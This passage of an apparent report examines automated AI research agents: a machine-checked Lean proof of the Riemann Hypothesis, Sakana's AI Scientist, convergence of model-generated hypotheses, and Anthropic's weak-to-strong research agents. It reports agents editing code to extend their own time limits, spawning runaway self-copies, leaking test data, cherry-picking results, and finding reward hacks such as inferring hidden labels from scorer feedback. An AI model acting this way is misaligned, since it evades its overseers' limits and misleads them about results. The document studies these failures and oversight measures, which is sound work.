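Computers did almost all of this work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche checked about 1.47 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and that nanoda took about 28 minutes. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no other unproved assumptions. The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained the steps of the proof but no executable code, so a malicious program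 in the original files could not affect them. FunSearch's stored answer lacked this kind of protection.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks of both versions. The shorter one proves the same five theorems, including a generalisation of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions, and six checkers accepted it.

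### What people still had to check

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor give this as the reason mathematicians should learn to read Lean even if AI writes it for them.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example of a theorem mistranslated into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is to let a, b, c and n range over ℕ, the natural numbers. But ℕ includes 0 in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, which would at least reveal the mistake. An error that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept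 the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Mathlib's version fits in one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, s is not of the form −2(n + 1) for any n in ℕ, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist can check the details. Because ℕ starts at 0, the excluded numbers start at −2. If ℕ started at 1, the exclusions would start at −4, and the zero at −2 would make the statement false. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

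*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had also reported a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not adjust the question to suit their answer. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim and the rest contain only the proof, so a reviewer needed to read only those two.

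Many other theorems are harder to review. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and as of 12 November Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, since an error would probably have made it false. This is a good argument for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, but it would be weaker for a new result, because nobody would know in advance whether the correct statement was true.

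A formal proof can also accompany a claim that it doesn't support. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the papers' main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

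An overseer of an automated mathematician should therefore have someone other than the agent write the formal statement and finalize it before the search begins. If the agent proposes its own conjectures, this is impossible, so a person has to read each important statement and all the definitions it uses.

Outside mathematics there is often nothing to formalise. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that this approach works only in fields with a reliable evaluator, such as algorithms, proofs and software. A proof checker could not have determined which compound was in one of the A-Lab's powders, because the answer depends on measurements as well as logic.

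### What a checked proof leaves out

Any checker would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if the agent had used computers without permission, copied its files elsewhere or misled its supervisor about its progress while searching for it. Only records of the agent's behaviour and limits on its actions can address such behaviour.

An experiment with a fusion reactor shows how a correct result can come from a harmful method. Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to keep the hot gas in the reactor stable by adjusting its magnetic coils. The network succeeded, and the measurements were genuine. But it used coils that served a different purpose, which strained the reactor so much that the physicists asked the team never to do it again. The training objective did not include mechanical strain. The team removed those coils from the network's action space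 and retrained it, and the new version also kept the gas stable.

Even checking a proof carries some risk if the reviewer has to run the agent's files. When Anthropic asked Xena to examine its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena compiled them in a sandbox, since code from an AI could in principle delete everything on the computer. The first attempt ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend Xena a machine with 96 processor cores. Smaller research groups may therefore depend on the company whose work they are reviewing, although an exported proof that anyone can download reduces this dependence.

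A proof can also pass a checker without anyone understanding it. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used several AI models to write a guide to the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still derived the central inequality from 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. This doesn't make the theorem less certain, but mathematicians will find it hard to judge what else the method can do until they understand it. Sernau's group released two editions of its shorter proof, and the one for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one.

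## The AI Scientist: from code templates to free choice of ideas

Few fields have a scorer as reliable as a proof checker. In machine learning, researchers usually test an idea by running an experiment, and other researchers judge whether the resulting paper is sound. The AI Scientist, a program from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, automates all of this, including the judging. Its first version, from 2024, modified code that people had written for it. A later version starts from a broad topic, chooses its own ideas and writes its own code.

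### How the templates worked

A template was a small, working experiment. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes three. One trained a network to generate points that form simple shapes, such as a circle or a dinosaur. Another trained a small language model on Shakespeare and two other collections of text. The third studied grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to answer new questions correctly long after it has memorised its training examples.

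The system then went through six steps:

1. People supplied the template, its results and one or two sample ideas, such as changing how many examples the network processes at once.
2. A language model proposed about 50 more ideas, with the code and its earlier ideas in the prompt. Each idea had a title, a plan for changing the code, and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility.
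3. The system searched a database of papers and discarded ideas that were too close to published work.
4. A coding assistant called Aider edited the template, and the system ran up to five experiments, each with a limit of two hours. If one failed, Aider received the error message and had up to four attempts to fix the code.
5. Aider plotted the results and wrote a paper, section by section.
6. An automated reviewer, also a language model, scored the paper using the guidelines of a major conference.

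Each paper cost about $10 to $15. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the four models tested, the AI Scientist produced 81 complete papers from 154 ideas across the three templates.

The prompt asked for ideas that the system could investigate with the template's code and without new datasets. The model wrote its ideas in English, and no list or grammar defined the hypothesis space. The template narrowed the ideas through the prompt's instruction and because departing from working code took effort. This restriction was weaker than the one on Adam, which could express only pairs of genes and enzymes.

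In practice the ideas stayed close to the template. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside assessment, concludes that the system reworked the code it received and did not devise new methods. One idea, a rule for stopping training early, added 392 characters to a program of 6,260, and the next revision added four more. Coding errors prevented 5 of the 12 ideas from running. In another case the system planned to compare four settings of a method but used the same setting every time.

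A list of ideas from one grokking run also shows some repetition. Idea 19 was to raise the learning rate (how much the network changes at each step) briefly at chosen points in training, and idea 32 was to raise it fivefold for short periods. The model's own scores did little to distinguish the ideas, since it gave 31 of the first 33 a nine out of ten for interest and the other two an eight.

### The time-limit episode

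Some experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the original paper on the system, reports that the system sometimes responded by trying to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a network with twice as many layers will grok sooner, but the experiment takes three hours and the limit is two. The system could train for fewer steps, write more efficient code or raise the limit. The hypothesis is the same in all three cases and doesn't involve time limits, so a reviewer who read it before the run would have had no reason to object.

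The template restricted what the system proposed to study, but Aider could write any Python code to study it. This freedom led to two other incidents. In one run, the code launched a new copy of itself, and the number of processes grew until a person intervened. In another, it saved a copy of the network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

The system handled a failed experiment by asking a coding assistant for a patch, and extending the time limit is one way to remove a timeout error. The model could have done this without wanting more time or power, so the episode is weak evidence about its motives. It is much stronger evidence that an overseer can't control an agent's actions by restricting its hypotheses.

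A sandbox controls an agent's actions by running its code in an isolated environment that limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer. The AI Scientist had very little sandboxing. Yamada and colleagues recommend running it in a container with restricted internet access and limits on storage and processes. A cap on processes would have stopped the copies, and a storage quota would have stopped the saved networks. A separate program that the agent cannot edit has to enforce the time limit. If that program stops the experiment after two hours, the agent cannot extend the limit by changing its own script. These measures work equally well whether the hypothesis space is narrow or open.

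However, sandboxing doesn't detect invalid experiments. With the language template, the system often "cheated" by giving the network some of the text it was supposed to predict, which produced impressive scores. Code like this can run inside a sandbox without breaking any of its rules, so an overseer needs to read the code or run a held-out test to find the problem.

Yamada and colleagues also mention some benefits of the missing guardrails. The system created an output folder that one template lacked, and it often designed new charts to suit its experiments. A strict sandbox could still allow both, since they only involve files in the experiment's own folder.

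### What the later version removed

The later version has no template. It starts from a topic and writes proposals that resemble paper abstracts, checking them against the literature as it goes. It then writes its first program from scratch and improves it in four stages: getting a prototype to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see which matter. At each stage the system tries many versions of the code, and a language model picks the best one to continue from. The system can also load public datasets from an online repository, and its prompt lists ten examples.

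People still choose the topic, the four stages and the computing budget. But removing the template changed the hypothesis space and also gave the agent control over part of the scorer. To move from tuning to the main experiments, the code has to beat a baseline on certain metrics, and the language model defines those metrics itself just after it comes up with the idea. An overseer who assumes that only the choice of ideas has become freer would miss the agent's role in scoring.

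The published description of its safeguards is unclear. Yamada and colleagues write that the generated code can interact with the operating system only through files in its working folder, but they also call the sandboxing minimal. The first statement may describe how the code normally behaves rather than a limit the system enforces.

### Peer review of the generated papers

The team submitted three papers written by the later version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not reach that average. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. The team judged that none of the three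 papers was good enough for the main conference.

People also helped to choose the papers. The team selected three of the system's 161 ideas. The system made 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups for these ideas, and the team picked one of each per idea. As Yamada and colleagues point out, the system would have produced the same three papers without any selection, along with many others at greater cost, but someone would still have had to find the three good papers among the rest.

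The successful paper reported a negative result. It tested whether a network learns arithmetic better if training penalises large differences between its representations of successive symbols, and found no improvement. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples were also in the training data, because the system had generated both sets at random without checking for duplicates. The overlap could have hidden a real benefit, because a network that has memorised the answers will score well with or without the penalty.

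Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap. One also describes the penalty as acting on the network's hidden state (its running memory), but the code applied it to the representations of the input symbols. The paper was ambiguous on this point, so the reviewer could hardly have known.

The automated reviewer has its own weaknesses. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 69% on past conference submissions. In an earlier experiment, one human committee predicted another's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66%, though the comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different sets of papers. The automated reviewer also accepted 45% of the papers that people had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees.

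This leniency matters when a system writes papers in bulk. Suppose 10 of 100 generated papers deserve acceptance. The automated reviewer wrongly rejects 17% of good papers, so it would accept about 8 of the 10. It would also accept about 41 of the other 90, so only about one in six accepted papers would be good.

Newer language models write better papers, according to the automated reviewer's scores. The newest models in that comparison date from mid-2025, so current models would probably do better. But a better-written paper can make readers less likely to suspect a flaw such as the duplicated test data.

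### Four tests of research practice

Luo and colleagues looked for flaws of this kind in the later version of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source research system. They used the symbol puzzle described earlier because they had invented it, so the language models could not have learned the answers in training. They ran four tests, each of which isolated one possible failure.

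| Possible failure | How the researchers isolated it | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks (standard tests) | Each system chose 4 of 20 puzzle datasets, which had random names and appeared in random order | Favoured datasets with high previous scores, or took the first few on the list |
| Data leakage | Random errors in the test labels put a ceiling on any honest score | Did not look at the test data, but sometimes created or cut down datasets without saying so in the paper |
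| Misuse of metrics | The task allowed several suitable metrics, and the researchers varied their order | Showed no sign of choosing flattering metrics, but were influenced by the order and sometimes replaced the metric that the user had requested |
| Selecting results afterwards | The researchers compared the training, validation and test scores of the experiments that each system preferred to report | Favoured experiments with strong test scores, even when the other scores were weak |

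In the first test, the systems could see each dataset's best previous score but not its difficulty. The researchers had made these scores higher for easier datasets, so choosing datasets with high scores meant choosing easier ones. The systems did not favour the datasets on which their own methods did well, and they tended to take the first few options, so their choices look more like a careless default than an attempt to inflate the results.

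To test for leakage, the researchers reversed 20% of the test labels at random in one setting. A system that discovers the true rule will disagree with every reversed label, so it scores 80%. A score well above 80% would mean that the system had used the test labels. Neither system did this. However, both sometimes replaced the data they were given with their own, which is also how the workshop paper ended up with duplicates in its test set.

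The fourth failure was the most serious, because it was part of how both systems worked. An internal reward decides which experiments go into the paper, and in both systems it could see the test scores. Suppose a system tries ten variants of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test of 1,000 examples. Chance alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

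The best of ten independent scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the system will typically report about 72%. No single experiment involves cheating, but the test data is no longer held out. Designers can prevent this by having the system choose between variants using validation data and withholding the test scores until the choice is final.

A reader of the finished paper cannot detect this kind of selection, because a paper that reports the best of ten experiments looks the same as a paper about a single experiment. Only the log shows the other nine experiments. This is why the audit described earlier worked much better with the logs and code than with the paper alone. The logs helped most in checking the choice of benchmarks, the metrics and the selection of results, because the system makes these decisions as it works. The code helped reveal faulty implementations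 and evaluations that did not match their description.

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require both for research by AI systems. Even with this material, the auditing model was wrong about one case in four, so it is better used to choose papers for closer inspection than to clear them.

### The hypothesis hivemind

Without a template, an agent can propose anything it can write, but the ideas it does propose may still cover a much narrower range. Yamada and colleagues found that The AI Scientist often proposed very similar ideas in different runs. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different models also propose similar ideas, in its "hypothesis hivemind" experiment.

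The researchers used 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. The models read 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 biology papers and, for each one, proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond it. In a second task, they saw only a summary of a paper's experiments and had to infer the hypothesis behind them. That task has a right answer, so the researchers expected similar responses. Each model answered ten times per paper and task, for a total of 24,480 hypotheses.

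To compare them, the researchers used a program that converts a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarities for new hypotheses were as follows:

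| Hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, two models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Answers from different companies' models were therefore only slightly less similar than repeated answers from the same model. In the task with a right answer, the similarity between answers from different companies' models was 0.77 in materials science and 0.81 in biology, so the open task produced more variety, but not much more.

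The researchers also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of hypotheses contains, using a measure called the Vendi score. It takes the table of similarities between all n hypotheses, divides it by n, finds its eigenvalues λ (numbers that show how far the hypotheses spread in independent directions) and calculates

effective number = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

A set of ten hypotheses scores 1 if they are all identical and 10 if no two have any similarity. Two hypotheses with a similarity of 0.64 give eigenvalues of 0.82 and 0.18, so they count as about 1.6 ideas.

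In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 ideas on average, while ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. By this measure, a laboratory that consults ten models instead of one gains less than one additional idea. For comparison, ten hypotheses about ten different papers counted as 6.5 ideas in materials science and 7.4 in biology.

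These numbers have several limitations. An embedding reflects a text's topic as well as its claim, so "the coating increases conductivity" and "the coating reduces conductivity" would probably have very similar embeddings, although they are rival hypotheses. The prompt also told the models to build on a gap identified in the paper, and a paper may identify only a few. Most importantly, the researchers did not give human scientists the same task, and specialists who had all read the same paper might converge too. The experiment is good evidence that switching models adds little variety, but it can't show that models are narrower than people.

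### A limit that nobody wrote down

Bisht and colleagues attribute the convergence to training. Language models learn from published research, which mostly leaves out failed experiments and the practical knowledge scientists gain in the laboratory. Developers then train the models further to give answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer familiar ones. The researchers worry, for example, that models asked for new battery materials will keep suggesting the few families that dominate the literature. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, because it did not compare the same models before and after preference training. Shared training texts alone could produce much of the convergence.

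Whatever the exact cause, the resulting limit is unlike those in older systems. Adam's builders could have found the missing concept of regulation by reading through its model. Nobody can read a language model's billions of parameters in this way, and no one decided what they should exclude. The limit isn't strict either. A model can write almost any sentence, but the probability of some hypotheses is so low that they will hardly ever appear. If a hypothesis has probability p each time the model answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

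1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A hypothesis with a one in a thousand probability per answer has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten answers. An overseer would need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Overseers can sample a model to learn what it tends to propose, but they can't tell from the samples which good explanations are missing. The probabilities also change with the prompt and every new version of the model.

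Narrow habits can keep an agent from finding the true explanation, as a misspecified hypothesis space does, but they do not reliably keep it from proposing something dangerous. Trained habits only make a harmful idea rare, whereas a space fixed by the designer can exclude it completely. If the idea has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each proposal, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million proposals.

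It also weakens the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. If models from different companies tend to produce the same explanations, they may also omit the same alternatives. The next section describes a similar narrowing among parallel agents in alignment research.

Bisht and colleagues suggest that research agents record each hypothesis in a public database before testing it. The database would show which ideas recur and provide material for training more varied models, though it wouldn't make the hypotheses more varied by itself. It would also expose the selection of results that Luo and colleagues found, because every abandoned hypothesis would be on record.

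### Evidence that models can have new ideas

AI systems can still come up with new ideas even though they tend to converge. One of The AI Scientist's proposals closely resembled a study that a human team later published in a physics journal, to considerable praise. The human team carried out the idea better. This is only one case, and the system generated so many ideas that a few were likely to match later work.

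Game-playing programs provide stronger examples. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that broke the accepted principles of the game. Dharna and colleagues recount that players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line of the board, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some experts thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered standard opening sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

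AlphaGo Zero could move away from human practice because it played against itself and the rules of Go determined who won. An unusual move that led to victories became more likely, whatever experts would have thought of it. Mathematics offers similarly reliable feedback. FunSearch's larger cap sets and the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 are clear evidence that language models can help produce results that no person had found.

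Bisht and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to the natural sciences, where an experiment can take months and its result still needs interpretation. They also argue that adding more agents as critics doesn't help, because critics only choose among ideas the model has already proposed. This is right for a system that generates a list and ranks it, but less convincing for one like FunSearch, where later programs built on the best earlier ones and this feedback changed what the model proposed next. If the scorer is good enough to guide a long search to useful results, the model's first ten ideas are a poor guide to what the search will eventually find.

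### What OpenHypBench can score

Testing an open-ended agent is difficult because it may give a correct answer that the examiners did not expect. *Searching for What Matters* introduces OpenHypBench, a test that partly solves this problem. It consists of 15 simulated worlds based on real datasets about subjects such as health, finance and education. The researchers planted 351 causal mechanisms in these worlds, then generated one to ten million rows of data for each world. The agent sees only the data, but the examiners also have access to the simulation.

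If an agent claims that going more than 47 days without a purchase makes customers more likely to leave, the examiners can test this by setting the gap above 47 days for simulated customers and below 47 days for matching ones, then comparing how many leave. Some variables are decoys that rise and fall with the outcome only because both have a common cause. Changing a decoy in the simulation doesn't change the outcome, so a claim that it affects the outcome fails. The agent must also estimate the size of the effect accurately. If the true increase is 6 percentage points, its estimate has to be between 5.4 and 6.6.

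This method gives credit for any claim that the simulation supports, even one the researchers never planted. The simulation supported 47% of the distinct claims made by HypAgent, the agent that recovered about half of the planted mechanisms. HypAgent's combined score for recovery and support was 0.49, compared with 0.35 for the next best method. To avoid repeating itself, HypAgent subtracts the effect of each mechanism it finds from the data before searching again. In principle this could also help with the narrowing in the hivemind experiment, but it needs data in which the agent can measure what remains unexplained.

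The test has its own bias, since Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the candidate mechanisms. If language models tend to generate the same hypotheses, the planted mechanisms may be unusually easy for them to generate. Claude Opus 4.8 also makes the final decision on whether an agent's claim matches a planted mechanism, though not on whether the simulation supports the claim.

OpenHypBench can't score whether a hypothesis is important or new to science, because its worlds are invented. It also can't score a hypothesis that introduces a new concept, because every claim has to concern variables already in the simulation. If someone built a similar test from Adam's model of yeast metabolism, an agent that correctly described BCY1 as a regulator would get no credit, because the simulation would have nothing for the gene to regulate.

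## Weak-to-strong research agents: open ideas under a fixed score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine AI agents chose their own methods but worked on a single problem with a single score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls them automated alignment researchers, meaning agents that propose and test ways to make AI models behave as intended. The agents scored far higher than two human researchers and found several ways to raise the score that nobody on the team had foreseen.

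### The problem and the score

Developers train today's models partly on people's judgements of their answers. This may stop working if models become much more capable than the people judging them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying the problem with two models: a weak one in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the advanced AI. The experiment has three steps:

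1. Train the weak model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train the strong model on these weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision.

Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually outperformed the weaker model, though it could have learned to copy the weaker model's mistakes. They suggest that the strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only have to elicit it. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

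The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the teacher is right 65% of the time, and the strong model would be right 85% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's labels, the PGR is (75 − 65) / (85 − 65) = 0.5. In this example, a PGR of 0.23 means an accuracy of 69.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means 84.4%. If the strong model does worse than the teacher, the PGR is negative.

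A PGR near 1 would not prove that people can supervise superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues point out that today's strong models learned from text written by people who could already do these tasks, which may make the right answers unusually easy to draw out. Future models may also be better at imitating human errors than today's strong models are at imitating a weak model's errors.

### What the researchers fixed and what they left open

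Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters, as the student. Both are small enough that each training run took less than two hours. The agents had to improve the student's predictions of which of two chat answers is better. The researchers kept two other tasks, judging maths solutions and computer programs, for later tests.

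The question and the scorer were therefore fixed, but the hypothesis space was open. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own sandbox for writing code and training models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and saved their code where the others could download it. A remote server held the correct labels. An agent could send predictions to the server as often as it liked, and the server returned a PGR each time. The researchers prescribed no workflow, so an agent could analyse data, run a small experiment or start a full training run whenever it chose.

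After 800 agent-hours over five days, the agents' best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

The comparison was uneven. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists it as a "bounded human comparison". The agents also repeatedly received scores on the same test examples, so the test data were no longer held out. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct labels many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks out of that process. Repeated testing probably inflated the 0.97 somewhat, though it is unlikely to explain the whole difference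 from 0.23.

Many of the methods are fairly simple. One trains the student first on the examples where the teacher is most confident and then on all of them (PGR 0.68). Another keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the text (0.75). A third rewards the student for being confident and for giving the same verdict when the two chat answers are swapped. This requires no correct labels, and it reached 0.93 in combination with other techniques.

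A fourth method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher's labels as noisy measurements. Suppose the untrained student gives answer A a 0.7 probability of being better, but the teacher prefers B, and the teacher is right about 60% of examples like this one. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the method leans towards A despite the teacher's label. It trains the student on these corrected probabilities and then uses the trained student to correct them again.

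Many of the directions that succeeded were ones Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Restricting the agents to methods the researchers believed in would probably have excluded some good ones.

### Starting directions, workflows and lists of ideas

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team received a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or giving some training examples more weight than others. The second team received no directions. It still reached almost three times the human baseline, but the team with directions improved faster and finished higher.

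The directions were deliberately vague. Clark quotes one in *Import AI 454*, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (drawing out what a model knows without using labels), which an agent still had to turn into a method. Such a direction changes where an agent starts but does not stop it from proposing something else, so it cannot replace a restriction meant to keep dangerous ideas out.

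More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In one set of development runs, they had to follow a fixed sequence: propose an idea, plan it, write the code, test it briefly, train in full and analyse the results. This committed them to full training before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. Without the sequence, they tended to test the assumption first with a small experiment.

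The researchers also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Agents performed much worse with this pool because it contained too many ideas of the same few kinds, and many that sounded sensible did not work. Agents choosing their own ideas could change course after an early failure, while those working from the pool spent computing time on ideas that had already begun to look bad.

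This is the closest the study comes to testing a designer-fixed space, but the evidence is limited. Wen and colleagues did not validate these findings at full scale. Claude wrote the pool, so the result does not show how a list written by human specialists would have performed. The fixed sequence controlled the order in which the agents worked on an idea, but left them free to propose any idea.

### How the researchers measured narrowing

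Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To track this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering, changes to the loss function and "other". At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families the agents were working on:

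H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working on a given family. If all nine agents work on self-training, the entropy is 0 bits. If each works on a different family, it is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With six on self-training, two on data filtering and one on the loss function, it is about 1.22 bits, equivalent to about 2.3 equally popular families. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without directions, but not in the team with them.

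The measure describes only what the agents are doing at one moment. A team that moved together through all eleven families would score zero at every step, even though it explored a lot over time. The score also depends on how the researchers drew the families, since two very different kinds of data filtering count as the same idea.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar narrowing with a different measure. Its agents rewrote a small language model's training program to reduce the model's prediction error within limits on size and time. The researchers grouped 200 proposals from each team of agents by wording and used entropy to estimate the effective number of distinct ideas.

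| Team | Effective number of ideas | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents with different roles | 134.8 | 0.73% |
| Ten agents with the same instructions | 41.1 | 0.60% |
| One agent | 61.9 | 0.52% |
| Ten agents with different roles but no record of earlier trials | 121.7 | 0.33% |

Giving ten agents different roles more than tripled the number of ideas they produced, but variety alone did not produce good results. The team without a record of earlier trials had almost as many ideas as the best team and improved the program least, because its agents could not learn from one another's failures. A single agent had more ideas than ten identical agents but achieved less. In a later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) likewise found no correlation between breadth of ideas and performance.

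Chance may explain part of the difference between Anthropic's two teams, since the comparison used only one team of each kind. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming task, and its final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. Each run tended to stay with the type of solution it had found early, even after much more computing time.

Cai and colleagues also found a way to widen the search without human directions. At set points, they started four copies of the agent with the same files but an empty conversation, let each work for a while and continued from the best one. Across 13 tasks, this raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the same computing budget. In a separate test on 11 of the tasks, clearing the conversation without making copies raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55. An agent's record of its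 own reasoning therefore seems to be one cause of narrowing.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, provide the human comparison that the "hypothesis hivemind" experiment lacked. They generated 219,655 research ideas with five language models and compared them with human papers from the same 155 research areas. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out in meaning than the human papers. They also stayed closer to the models' starting papers than later human papers citing the same work did. The comparison is imperfect because it sets AI proposals against published papers that took months of work. Four of the five models were also fairly small, though the largest difference in spread came from the fifth, GPT-5.4.

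In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem, built the datasets and the scorer, supplied the directions, and disqualified the agents' invalid solutions. Clark's argument that supplying the directions was their only meaningful role understates their part.

### Reward hacks that nobody predicted

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on. For the programming task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess from difficulty alone. The agents still found four kinds of reward hack:

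- Dataset shortcuts. In the maths data, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could choose it and ignore the teacher. In the programming data, an agent worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more errors.
- Lucky seeds. A random seed sets the chance elements of a training run. An agent could train with many seeds, keep the run with the best test score and use that model to train the next one.
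- Information from the scorer. Agents used changes in the returned score to infer some of the hidden labels.
- Solving the task without the teacher. Agents ran the programs that the student was supposed to judge and saw for themselves which ones worked.

Choosing the best of many runs inflates a score, as in The AI Scientist, and PGR magnifies the effect. In the earlier example, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to PGR. If accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 independent runs will be about 2.5 points above the average. The best run of a method with an average PGR of 0.50 would then score about 0.63.

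The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was very low, at about ten across hundreds of hours of work, and a cap that low would remove most of the feedback that guides honest work. With a more practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same hacks.

### Would a fixed list of methods have helped?

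If the designers had allowed only a list of methods, such as self-training, data filtering and confidence weighting, much would have depended on who wrote the code for each one.

| Reward hack | Would the list block it if agents write the code? | Would it if designers write the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset shortcuts | No | It would block deliberate ones, but training could still pick up a pattern by itself |
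| Lucky seeds | No | No, if agents can repeat a run and see each test score |
| Information from the scorer | No | Only if agents also cannot edit the predictions before submitting them |
| Solving the task without the teacher | No | Yes, if the methods never run the programs being judged |

If the agents write the code, a list restricts them as little here as the template did in The AI Scientist. For example, an agent could call its method "confidence weighting" and give the highest confidence to the most common maths answer.

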